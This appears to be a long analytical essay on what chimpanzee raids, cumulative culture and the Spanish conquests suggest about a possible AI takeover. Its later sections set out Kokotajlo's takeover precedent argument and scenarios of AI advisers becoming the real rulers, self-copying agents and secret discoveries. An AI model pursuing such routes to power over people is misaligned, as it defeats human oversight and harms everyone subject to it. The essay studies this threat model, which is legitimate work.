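Researchers have tested the square law on chimpanzees by playing recorded calls of strangers from hidden speakers and watching whether the listeners approach. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) found that a model based on the square law predicted the listeners' willingness to enter a contest. *Ecological and social factors affect the occurrence and outcomes of intergroup encounters* reports similar results from observations of the Kanyawara community, also in Kibale National Park. Chimpanzees who heard strangers were more likely to answer and approach when their party had more males, and their decision to escalate depended mainly on numerical strength.

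These tests cover when chimpanzees choose to fight, but not whether the law predicts who gets hurt. Still, the law offers a good reason to wait for a large majority. Johnson and MacKay consider a side that outnumbers equally skilled opponents by three to one and fights until it has killed them all. They calculate that each of its members has a one in three chance of dying under the linear law, but only about a one in 18 chance under the square law.

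The square law has weaker support from human warfare. Johnson and MacKay, who think that the law shaped human evolution, call the evidence for it in battle outcomes "scant". Early findings supported it, but the picture is now more mixed, and battles on land and in the air mostly look closer to the linear law. One reason is that the smaller side can usually reduce the disadvantage of being outnumbered by fighting back to back or choosing a place that only a few enemies can enter at a time. A lone chimpanzee has no one to stand back to back with, so the square law should fit raids better than large battles. Even in a raid, only three or four attackers can reach an unarmed victim at once, so a tenth attacker adds little.

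Terrain can turn one kind of fight into the other. Johnson and MacKay describe two fights in which Sioux warriors outnumbered US Army soldiers by roughly 25 to one. In 1866, some 2,000 warriors surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed them all. In 1867, 1,000 warriors attacked 26 soldiers and a few civilians who had taken cover behind wagons. The warriors came up a narrow ravine, where those in front blocked the aim of those behind, and withdrew after several hours. The soldiers in the second fight also had new breech-loading rifles and thousands of rounds of ammunition, so the ravine wasn't the only difference.

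Chimpanzees also seem to understand something about terrain. *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts* describes their use of high ground in conflicts with neighbours. A raid also requires finding a victim who is alone and leaving before help arrives. World-modelling therefore helps chimpanzees win these fights by letting them bring their greater numbers to the right place.

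Retreat and fear are more serious problems for the equations. Taken literally, both laws have the losing side fight to the last member, but real fighters run away, as the silverbacks did at Loango. Johnson and MacKay note that in hand-to-hand battles most deaths usually occur after one side has started to flee, so which side loses its nerve first may matter most. Lanchester knew that morale and tactics could change a result, but he thought this did not invalidate the mathematics. That is fair if the laws are used to work out what numbers are worth when all else is equal, though they are poor at predicting a particular battle.

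### When the smaller group attacks

The Ngogo community later split into two groups that fought a war, which shows that a group's strength depends on more than its numbers. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the split. On 24 June 2015, chimpanzees from the community's western and central clusters met near the middle of the territory. Normally they would have mingled, but the western ones ran away and the central ones chased them. By 2018 the clusters were separate groups. The Western group had 10 mature males and the Central group about 30, according to Down To Earth's *When bonds break*.

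If all the males on both sides met in one open fight, the square law would make the Central group nine times as strong. Yet ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence* reports that the Western group carried out all the lethal raids researchers observed. From 2018 through 2024, researchers saw or strongly inferred attacks on seven adult males and 17 infants of the Central group, according to SciTechDaily's *Largest Known Wild Chimpanzee Community Breaks Apart After Decades of Unity* (2026). More may have died, since other chimpanzees disappeared without a clear cause. The researchers believe that close bonds among the Western chimpanzees, some formed years before the split, outweighed the Central group's greater numbers.

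The square law can explain this if the Western males stayed together and the Central males did not. Ten fighters who meet 30 equally strong opponents three at a time would beat all of them and have about three fighters left. In practice they could do better, because raiders can avoid fights when the odds are bad. This is only a possible explanation, and it applies less well to the infants, who could be killed without a contest between males. The Western group had also not overpowered its rival by April 2026, when KIOS's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us* reported that the fighting was still going on.

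In all of these fights, coordination made physical force more effective but did not replace it. The raiders could kill because each had the teeth and muscles to injure another chimpanzee, and acting together let them use that strength on one victim at a time. Under the square law, a side whose members can do no damage has no fighting strength, however large or well coordinated it is. AI agents could add to their numbers by copying themselves, but in a physical fight the copies would still need machines or people able to do the damage.

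## Stranded explorers, Tasmania and the Neanderthals

In a chimpanzee raid, only allies who are present can help, whereas humans also benefit from techniques inherited from people who died long ago. We can get some idea of the value of this cumulative culture from what happens to capable people who suddenly have to live without the right techniques.

### Burke and Wills

In August 1860 an expedition left Melbourne to make the first south-to-north crossing of Australia. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* describes it as one of the most expensive in Australian history. It took 27 camels, an oak table and 50 gallons of rum to revive the camels. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, had never explored before, but William John Wills could survey and navigate. Burke, Wills, John King and Charles Gray reached the mangrove swamps near the north coast in February 1861.

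Gray died on the way back. The other three got to their depot at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior, on 21 April, about nine hours after the men waiting there had left. They found a month's worth of buried food and tried to walk to a distant station but never reached it. By the end of June, Burke and Wills had died of malnutrition.

The Yandruwandha, the Aboriginal people of the area, were living along the same creek and had been giving the explorers food. The Yandruwandha ate nardoo, a clover-like fern containing an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1). Too little thiamine causes beriberi, which weakens people and can kill them. The Yandruwandha prepared nardoo in a way that made it safer. The National Museum of Australia says Burke and Wills ate it raw, while State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says the men copied the Yandruwandha's nardoo cakes but didn't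 know they had to soak the plant in water.

As with the cyanide in manioc, they could not tell from eating the meal that it was harming them. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness, and that it satisfied his appetite. King eventually found the Yandruwandha, who took him in, and he was still alive when a relief party arrived in September.

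The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses stories of stranded European explorers to argue that individual intelligence matters much less than people think. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarises his view that humans can live in so many habitats and dominate most other animals because of the tools and institutions that cumulative culture has produced, and that individual cleverness would not be enough. On this view, Burke and Wills died because two months was far too short to work out what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

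The case is strong evidence that intelligence, courage and expensive equipment are not enough to survive in an unfamiliar place. It is weaker evidence that the men died because they didn't know the recipe. They were exhausted before they began to live on nardoo, and several members of their supply party also died, of malnutrition and dysentery. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* adds that the Yandruwandha's preparation neutralised only part of the enzyme, and that their varied diet gave them vitamins. The explorers would therefore also have needed to know what else to eat and where to find it.

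The explorers could have asked the Yandruwandha for help, but according to State Library Victoria, Burke disliked depending on people he considered inferior and rudely refused their gifts of food. King lived because the Yandruwandha shared what they had with him, so a failure of cooperation explains the deaths about as well as a lack of knowledge does.

Some broader observations fit Henrich's view. A post in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but do not control them, and that leopards quite often kill chimpanzees. A commenter there adds that *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, while farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing perhaps 5,000 years ago. Human power has grown enormously since farming began, probably too fast for a change in the brain to explain. The brain still matters, though, since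 no other animal has accumulated anything similar.

Knowing how to live at Cooper Creek also did not determine who later controlled the land. The relief parties that searched for Burke and Wills found good grazing country, and more Europeans settled in the interior. A theory of that kind of power has to explain why one society accumulates more technology than another.

### How a society could lose a skill

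Henrich's own theory is about the number of people who learn from one another. He developed it in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain what happened in Tasmania, an island south of mainland Australia. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, when it was still joined to the mainland. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea rose and cut them off.

Henrich reports that when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools and hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and several kinds of fishing spear. The Tasmanians' ancestors also seem to have had more kinds of tools. At Rocky Cape, an archaeological site in Tasmania, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years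 ago. The ratio had risen to 15 to one 3,000 years later, and about 500 years after that the bone tools disappeared.

Henrich does not think the Tasmanians became less intelligent. His model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and he uses it to work out what happens when the number of learners changes.

Suppose that *N* people practise a skill, such as making fishing nets, and that everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. The model then has three steps:

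1. The best person in a large group is usually further above average than the best person in a small one. The expected gap is *β* ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *β* measures how much people's results vary.
2. Copying loses skill. The typical learner falls short of the best person by an amount *α*, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
3. A few learners do much better than the typical one, through luck or experiment, and some even surpass the person they copied. This raises the average result by *εβ*, where *ε* is a constant of about 0.577 that comes from the bell-like, lopsided curve Henrich chose to describe the results.

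Adding these up gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

If the result is positive, the skill improves, and if it is negative, the skill decays. The two effects balance when the number of learners is

*N*\* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

Comparing a hard skill (*α* = 8) with an easier one (*α* = 5) when *β* is 1 shows what the equation implies. The values of *α* and *β* are invented, but Henrich also uses a fall from 4,000 to 1,000 learners as an illustration.

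| | Fishing nets (*α* = 8) | Throwing clubs (*α* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed to keep the skill | about 1,670 | about 83 |
| Change per generation with 4,000 learners | +0.87 | +3.87 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | −0.52 | +2.48 |

With 4,000 learners, club-making and net-making both improve. With 1,000, the clubs still get better but the nets get worse, although nobody is less clever. In Henrich's account, the decline ends once people have switched to techniques easy enough for the smaller group to maintain. This could explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools slowly improved while their bone tools disappeared.

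Because *N* appears in the equation only inside a logarithm, growing from 1,000 to 4,000 learners helps no more than growing from 10 to 40. Variation among learners also helps, because if everyone makes the same mistakes, there are few lucky results for the next generation to copy.

### Tests on islands and in laboratories

Henrich disputes the view that the Tasmanians had simple tools because warm clothing or fishing wasn't worth the effort in their climate. He points to the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and also hunted seals. They had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and canoes with paddles. They also outnumbered the Tasmanians at least two to one and had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland,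 and they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging groups.

Comparing many societies is a better test than picking out a few. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the tools that ten island societies used for fishing and other marine foraging around the time of early European contact. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula, in what is now Vanuatu, to 71 in Hawaii. Islands with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. Islands suit the question because the sea limits how much their people can learn from others, but the sample was small and the researchers had only rough measures of contact between islands.

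In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found the same relationship among 40 farming and herding groups. In the surveys of hunter-gatherers that *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reviews, however, the risk of running out of food predicts complex tools better than population density does. People who may starve if a hunt fails have a strong reason to make elaborate equipment, even if there are few of them.

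Maxime Derex and colleagues controlled group size in a 2013 laboratory experiment with one simple technology and one that took more steps to produce. Henrich and his colleagues say such experiments demonstrate the "Tasmanian effect", the loss of complex skills in small groups. *Complexity and technological evolution* accepts the Derex experiment as evidence that group size affects whether people maintain a technology, but notes that it did not test whether technologies become more complex, which is the other half of Henrich's theory.

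A later experiment with paper planes went against the theory. Participants in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) could learn from one, two or four earlier participants. Those with more people to learn from had access to better planes, as Henrich's model predicts. But only the planes in the one-person condition flew further over the generations, and they improved about as much as those of people who worked alone. Participants with four planes to study may have had too much to remember. A few minutes with paper planes are very different from years of apprenticeship, but the result still exposes a gap in the model, which doesn't account for learners who can't pick out the best example or take it in.

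### The dispute over the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read has repeatedly criticised the model. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, he argues that neither the Tasmanian evidence nor the fishing tools of Oceania support it. Henrich had already defended the model in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), and Read answered in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that Henrich had ignored the model's conflict with the data on hunter-gatherers.

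In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the model's assumptions and the evidence for it. They say that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, whereas in the model everyone copies the most skilled person in the whole population. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or copy whatever most people do, a larger population does not increase skill. They add that people who lose an expert could practise more, or keep using their nets even if they catch 90 fish instead of 100.

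They say that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder. If this is right, isolation can't have removed the hardest skills first. Henrich describes the boats much less favourably, as crude canoe-rafts that women sometimes had to pull while swimming.

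Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex tools. Only two supported the theory. Even those two results may have another explanation, because larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time carpenter can master harder techniques than someone who also has to hunt.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

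Δ*z̄* = *p*[−*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)]

A small *p* slows the process but leaves the critical number of learners unchanged. Population size stops mattering only if *p* is exactly zero. They cite evidence that people do learn from successful outsiders, for example that Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters. They also say that *N* is the number of people who share information, so a census of one hunter-gatherer group is a poor measure of *N* if its members often meet their neighbours.

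The algebra is a convincing answer to the objection about parents. The argument about who counts as a learner is also reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can explain away any small group with complex tools by saying it must have had good contacts. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure those contacts independently. Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on it.

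The loss of technology in Tasmania is therefore a doubtful example, and population size looks like one influence among several. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) calls the findings mixed and the hypothesis highly debated. The case for cumulative culture is much stronger, because both sides of this dispute accept that people learn most of their techniques from others.

### The Neanderthals

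Neanderthals are a harder test because they differed from their rivals in more than culture. They lived in Europe and western Asia and had powerful, stocky bodies and brains about as large as those of *Homo sapiens*. They also seem to have lived in smaller and more isolated groups. Modern humans spread into their territory, and by around 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals had disappeared as a separate population. The two groups interbred, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa usually carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

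Strong bodies and large brains were evidently not sufficient to save them. What modern humans had instead is much less clear.

Henrich suggests that modern humans lived in larger groups than Neanderthals and had more contact between groups. If so, the two could have been equally intelligent, but useful inventions would have spread further among modern humans and been less likely to disappear. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* similarly concludes that populations with similar minds can leave very different tools behind.

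The main alternative is that modern humans were better at thinking, perhaps at language or planning. Brains of the same size can work differently, so similar brain size doesn't rule this out. But simple tools are poor evidence for it. The Tasmanians had the same kind of brain as everyone alive today, yet a future archaeologist who found only their two dozen kinds of tools might wrongly conclude that they were less intelligent. This holds whether or not Henrich is right about why their tools were so simple.

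Population size could also have decided the outcome without affecting technology. If 1,000 Neanderthals had joined 9,000 newcomers and everyone had the same number of children, there would eventually be no separate Neanderthals, and the whole population would have about 10% Neanderthal ancestry. This would happen even if neither group had better tools or plans. The actual share is lower, but we can't infer the original numbers from it because later migration and natural selection may have reduced it.

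Vaesen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that population growth made modern humans more inventive. They re-examine a 2009 model by Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas, which links growing populations to the Upper Palaeolithic, the period when more complex tools and art became common. Newer genetic estimates suggest that this change happened in Africa while populations were shrinking, and in Europe when the population was at a historic low. If these estimates are right, population size is a poor explanation for the new technology, though the estimates have wide margins of error and a small population may still be well connected.

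Climate is the remaining possible explanation. *Expanding the causal menu* says that swings between warm and cold became most extreme in the last several hundred thousand years, which would have made food supplies less reliable. A run of bad years could have destroyed small Neanderthal groups. Yet Neanderthals had survived earlier cold periods, so climate doesn't by itself explain why they vanished after modern humans arrived. And if the risk of hunger leads people to invent complex tools, Neanderthals in ice-age Europe had as much reason as anyone to invent them.

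These explanations are compatible, since a harsh climate could have made groups smaller and more isolated, and so less able to preserve skills. It is also unclear whether modern humans overpowered the Neanderthals or outcompeted and absorbed them. The Neanderthal case shows that a group can disappear without a clear disadvantage in strength or brain size, but it doesn't show which advantage modern humans had.

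### What AI systems inherit

Burke and Wills had two months to learn how to live at Cooper Creek, whereas a language model, an AI system that learns from enormous amounts of text, starts out with much of what humanity has written down. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* lists several advantages of this. A single system can absorb far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and could apply a finding from one field to another without waiting decades for the specialists to meet. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, but a trained system could be copied in minutes.

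Henrich wrote his equation for humans, but it gives one way to think about such copies. An exact copy loses nothing, so *α* is zero, and even a small group of agents would keep every skill it had. But exact copying doesn't improve those skills. To improve them, agents would have to experiment, recognise the best result and pass it on, and copies that think alike might keep making the same mistakes. A million identical agents may therefore contribute much less variety than a million people. Developers or the agents themselves could reduce this problem by giving copies different training or tasks.

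One commenter doubts that inherited knowledge makes AI systems superhuman and says they rely on a "culture overhang". The commenter argues that even if someone had had the code and computing power to train a language model in 1950, the model might not have been able to do much, because there was no internet to train it on. This is a fair account of where the knowledge comes from, but it leaves largely open what an AI system can do with that knowledge or learn afterwards from its own experiments.

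A stronger reason for doubt is that humans have this knowledge too. In a conflict with AI agents, people could use the same books, and other AI systems could help them find what they needed. Another commenter argues that the step from chimpanzees to humans can't be repeated, because a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and AI systems could only do it faster. But speed alone could be decisive if agents made a century's worth of discoveries in a year and kept them secret, leaving people a century behind. Whether agents could work that fast depends on the subject, since experiments on crops, for example, still take as long as the crops take to grow.

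Many skills have also never been written down. Henrich describes how people in Tierra del Fuego made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps, with seven tools and four kinds of wood, and how small errors could ruin it. A written list of the steps may not teach anyone how to straighten a gnarled branch. He notes that even a learner watching an expert sees only part of what the expert knows, and a text usually contains less than a demonstration. AI agents could fill some of these gaps with videos, sensors and practice, if they had machines to practise with.

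Until then, they would depend on people for unwritten skills, including those that keep power stations and chip factories running. Agents that turned against these people too early could end up like Burke, who drove away the hosts he needed. This gives humans some power over the agents, but only while the people with the skills can refuse to help.

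## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

The Spaniards who invaded Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century depended on tens of thousands of local people they recruited to fight on their side, whereas Burke refused help from the people who could have kept him alive. Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his allies took the capital of the Aztec empire. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, sees these conquests as evidence that a small group can overpower millions of people without an overwhelming advantage.

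### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The Mexica, the people at the centre of the Aztec empire, lived in Tenochtitlan, an island city of over 200,000 people where Mexico City now stands. They collected tribute from other city-states but mostly let them govern themselves. In September 1519 Cortés marched into Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the empire for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought him, then joined him, and in November the Mexica ruler Moctezuma let Cortés and his allies into Tenochtitlan.

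Cortés claimed that he took Moctezuma prisoner a week later and ruled the empire through him for months. The historian Camilla Townsend doubts this in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), because the Spaniards relied on the city for food and Cortés told nobody outside Mexico about the supposed capture. She thinks he seized Moctezuma only in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés for leading an illegal expedition.

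Cortés defeated the newcomers and recruited hundreds of them. But his men in the capital massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. On the night of 30 June 1520, the Spaniards fled along the causeways. Townsend estimates that they lost 400 to 600 men, plus at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans. Other estimates are higher.

The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. By April 1521, Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers. Estimates of the number of indigenous allies who joined him in the siege of Tenochtitlan range from 50,000 to 200,000, so Spaniards made up less than 2% of the army. The city fell on 13 August, after eleven weeks.

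### Peru, from 1532

In Peru, an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in about 1526. Another son, Atahualpa, fought a civil war against a brother, and Atahualpa's generals won it in April 1532. That November, Atahualpa came to the main square of Cajamarca, a town in the northern highlands, to meet Pizarro. He brought several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards, 62 of them on horseback, ambushed the party, killed many of the attendants and captured the emperor. His army outside the town did not rescue him.

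Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, executed him in July 1533 and took Cuzco, the capital, that November with the help of indigenous allies. The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. In 1536 he rebelled, besieged Cuzco for ten months and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the city. The last Inca resistance ended in 1572, 40 years after the Spaniards captured Atahualpa in an afternoon.

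### Steel, horses and ships

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, denies that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reproduces a passage from the book in which he gives guns little credit. Cannons were few and hard to move, damp ruined the powder, and a man with an early firearm was lucky to fire once before he had to use it as a club. Steel swords were far more useful. They were longer and less brittle than the Mexica's obsidian weapons, and a Spaniard could fight for hours and kill many people while suffering only light wounds.

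Townsend adds horses, armour and crossbows to the Spaniards' advantages. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout, and on open ground the Spaniards were almost invincible. After they had regrouped in 1520, they fought numerous battles over several weeks before one of them died of his wounds. They were more vulnerable in narrow places, and on at least two occasions opponents ambushed and killed more than 40 Spaniards in gorges.

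Swords and horses, which count as physical competence, gave each Spaniard a large advantage, but it was far too small for the Spaniards to win alone. If 900 of them had faced 80,000 warriors, each would have needed to be 89 times as effective as an opponent under Lanchester's linear law, and about 7,900 times as effective under his square law.

Cortés had 13 small warships built for the lake around Tenochtitlan, where they sank many canoes. Ocean-going ships also kept bringing him men, horses and powder: seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. He began with 500 men and had 900 in the final campaign, so at least about 400 must have come later. The ocean-going ships were therefore valuable partly because they let a small expedition draw on the cooperation of a much larger society.

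The defenders learned quickly, but neither empire had long to catch up. The Mexica made extra-long spears against horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners couldn't aim. But they sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had no ammunition and didn't know how to use it. In Peru, the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, according to *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of recent histories.

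### Smallpox

The Spaniards benefited from smallpox because many of them had become immune as children, but they neither planned nor controlled the epidemics, so this advantage did not come from any of the three capabilities. The disease reached Tenochtitlan after the Mexica had expelled the Spaniards, and it killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor.

Townsend thinks disease didn't decide the war in Mexico, since it also weakened Cortés's allies. That is a fair point about the number of warriors, but an epidemic that kills a ruler in the middle of a war does harm beyond the loss of warriors. In Peru, disease killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war.

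### Winning allies among the people to be conquered

The Tlaxcalans gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a safe place to recover, and knowledge of the country and how its armies fought. Recruiting them was an act of social cooperation, but historians disagree about whether Cortés was using the Tlaxcalans or they were using him.

The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the alliance made sense to the Tlaxcalans because victorious states in central Mexico usually demanded tribute but left their subjects' politics, religion and economy alone. The Tlaxcalans could therefore expect to replace a hostile empire with a better arrangement. Although they judged their old enemy well, they had no experience of the kind of empire Spain was building, which ruled its subjects much more directly.

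Restall emphasises that indigenous leaders had plans of their own. According to Dyck, Restall now regrets the term "native allies", because local leaders often started these alliances themselves. In a review of Restall's later work, the history website Not Even Past says that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre of nobles in the city of Cholula to punish it for switching to the Aztec side. Cortés had described the massacre as his own move against treachery. HistoryNet reports Restall's view that Cortés was a mediocre captain who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples.

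Townsend gives fear more weight. Before the Tlaxcalans made peace, Cortés burned more than ten of their villages, one of which had over 3,000 houses. She argues that Spanish technology kept the allies loyal, because they saw that their families couldn't survive Cortés's attacks and that ships would keep coming. During the final siege, many allies left after the Mexica captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards. The usual explanation for their return is that the Mexica priests' prediction of victory within eight days failed. But Cortés's own account puts their return right after news of another ship with powder and crossbows. That order of events fits Townsend's view, though Cortés had reasons to make Spanish power look decisive.

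These explanations are compatible. The Tlaxcalans hated the empire, and Cortés had shown them that he was a dangerous enemy and could be a useful ally. When a few hundred exhausted Spaniards reached Tlaxcala after the flight from Tenochtitlan, their hosts could probably have killed them all. The Tlaxcalans helped them instead, and never had such a good chance to destroy them again. They kept some autonomy for the rest of the century and fought in later Spanish conquests. But by helping Cortés overpower the Mexica, his allies had helped Spain take control of the region, and they eventually lost much of their own power.

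The divisions Cortés exploited existed before he came, so like smallpox they were a circumstance rather than a capability. But discovering and using them took both world-modelling and cooperation. Pizarro did the same in Peru, where many people hated Atahualpa after the civil war and the Incas had conquered others fairly recently.

### Interpreters, intelligence and experience

Cortés learned from his interpreters how the empire controlled its subjects, and concluded that his best strategy was to turn those subjects against it. This was good world-modelling, but he got the information from other people, sometimes by force. His main interpreter, Malintzin, was an enslaved teenager.

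Moctezuma was also well informed about the Spaniards. Townsend describes how he had lookouts watch the coast after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, sent painters to record the number of men, horses and boats, and constantly received messengers as Cortés approached. She finds little evidence for the story that he mistook Cortés for a god. In her view, he let the Spaniards into the capital because he knew they won battles on open ground. A fight with heavy losses nearby would have made the Mexica look weak, and their subjects might have rebelled.

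If she is right, Moctezuma had an accurate model of his situation but no good options. However, he and the other Mexica knew almost nothing about Spain, while Europeans had been printing reports about the Americas for years. In July 1520 the German artist Albrecht Dürer saw Aztec treasures on display in Brussels.

The Spaniards also had more experience of conquering strangers. Spain had already taken the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro captured Atahualpa much as Cortés had captured Moctezuma. Such experience improves world-modelling, but Pizarro gained it through cumulative culture. He was illiterate, so he must have learned it from other people. Atahualpa had just won a war and understood deception, but no one had told him what had happened in Mexico.

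### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Kokotajlo answered the claim that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. People sometimes support that claim by pointing out that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't conquer the world.

His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander. Between 1506 and 1513, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers, Afonso seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. The argument then goes roughly like this:

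1. Three small forces from one corner of Europe conquered much larger opponents within about 30 years, which is too many successes to put down to luck or individual genius.
2. Their technology was better but not overwhelmingly so, since their opponents could and did kill them.
3. Technology was also not enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico.
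4. The missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from experience.
5. A modest lead in technology and cunning can therefore be enough, even for a group that starts with few resources, knows little about its target and fights within its own ranks.

An AI system might then need only a modest lead of the same kind. Kokotajlo suggests picturing people with AI advisers defeating people without them, rather than robots fighting humans. By the end, the advisers might be the real rulers and use the people who obeyed them to suppress the rest. This outcome depends on how well AI systems can persuade people, which researchers have begun to test in experiments.

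Kokotajlo explained the mechanism more fully in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which describes a takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror becomes the leader whom people expect others to follow, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. A fairly small advantage can matter enormously if it makes a force grow with each battle instead of shrinking. A force of 500 that doubled with every victory, because its new allies outnumbered its dead, would have 128,000 fighters after eight victories. If it instead shrank by a tenth each time, it would have about 215.

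### Objections to the argument

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that disease explains the American conquests far better than technology or cunning. Kokotajlo answered that if disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, the Spaniards would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times as strong as them on paper, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett thinks this treats a dying society as a smaller version of a healthy one. When most people are dead, sick or caring for the sick, the chain of command breaks down and the society may lose nearly all its power.

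Kokotajlo first added a caveat about "times of chaos" but withdrew it after reading three history books. His case is stronger for Mexico than for Peru. In Mexico, Tlaxcala had joined Cortés before smallpox arrived, and far fewer than 90% of the population had died by the time the capital fell. In Peru, an epidemic had helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett concludes that people should worry about AI systems that engineer pandemics, which is a different route to power from the one Kokotajlo describes.

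Another objection is that the Spanish had a huge technological lead rather than a modest one. A commenter on the AI Impacts post quotes a military historian who puts indigenous military technology thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia. He thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages. If so, the conquests show what a huge lead can do but are little evidence of what a small one can do. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Spanish were nearly annihilated several times. Both accounts can be true, since a force that is nearly unbeatable in an open field can still be helpless on a causeway.

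In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that Europeans had any general military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa before the late eighteenth century. He argues that they often depended on the tolerance of local rulers, many of whom cared about land and left the sea to others. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a large technological lead wasn't necessary, but it makes Afonso a less impressive example, because taking ports that an empire doesn't greatly value is much easier than taking the empire. Kokotajlo's best answer is Malacca, an independent city-state that Afonso captured even though it had more people and a larger army than he did.

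Townsend's history raises a problem for step 3 of the argument. Five hundred local warriors with Spanish equipment would have had no ships to bring them more powder and horses, so they might have failed for lack of supplies rather than lack of cunning. She believes Cortés or some later expedition was bound to win eventually because Europe could keep sending people. On this view, Cortés had a very large group behind him. An AI system acting alone would be worse off unless it could copy itself or acquire resources along the way.

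### The Mapuche

Spain did much worse in southern Chile. The Mapuche there lived in independent communities, without an emperor or a capital, and chose war leaders when they needed them. The Incas had already failed to conquer them, and in 1553 Mapuche warriors killed Pedro de Valdivia, the Spanish governor. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and knew how the Spaniards used their horses.

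Over the following decades the Mapuche became skilled riders themselves. They killed another governor in 1598 and within about six years forced the Spaniards to abandon their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain recognised the river as a frontier in 1641. The Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied their land in the second half of the nineteenth century.

The Mapuche also suffered from epidemics, and some fought on the Spanish side, so neither disease nor local allies guaranteed a Spanish victory. Unlike the Incas, the Mapuche had no single ruler whom the Spaniards could capture and give orders through, and peace with one community didn't bind the others. They also had decades to adopt horses from the Spaniards, which the Incas did not. Forests, rain and distance from the main Spanish settlements helped them too, and their land offered less wealth than Mexico or Peru,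 so decentralisation and horses may not fully explain why they held out.

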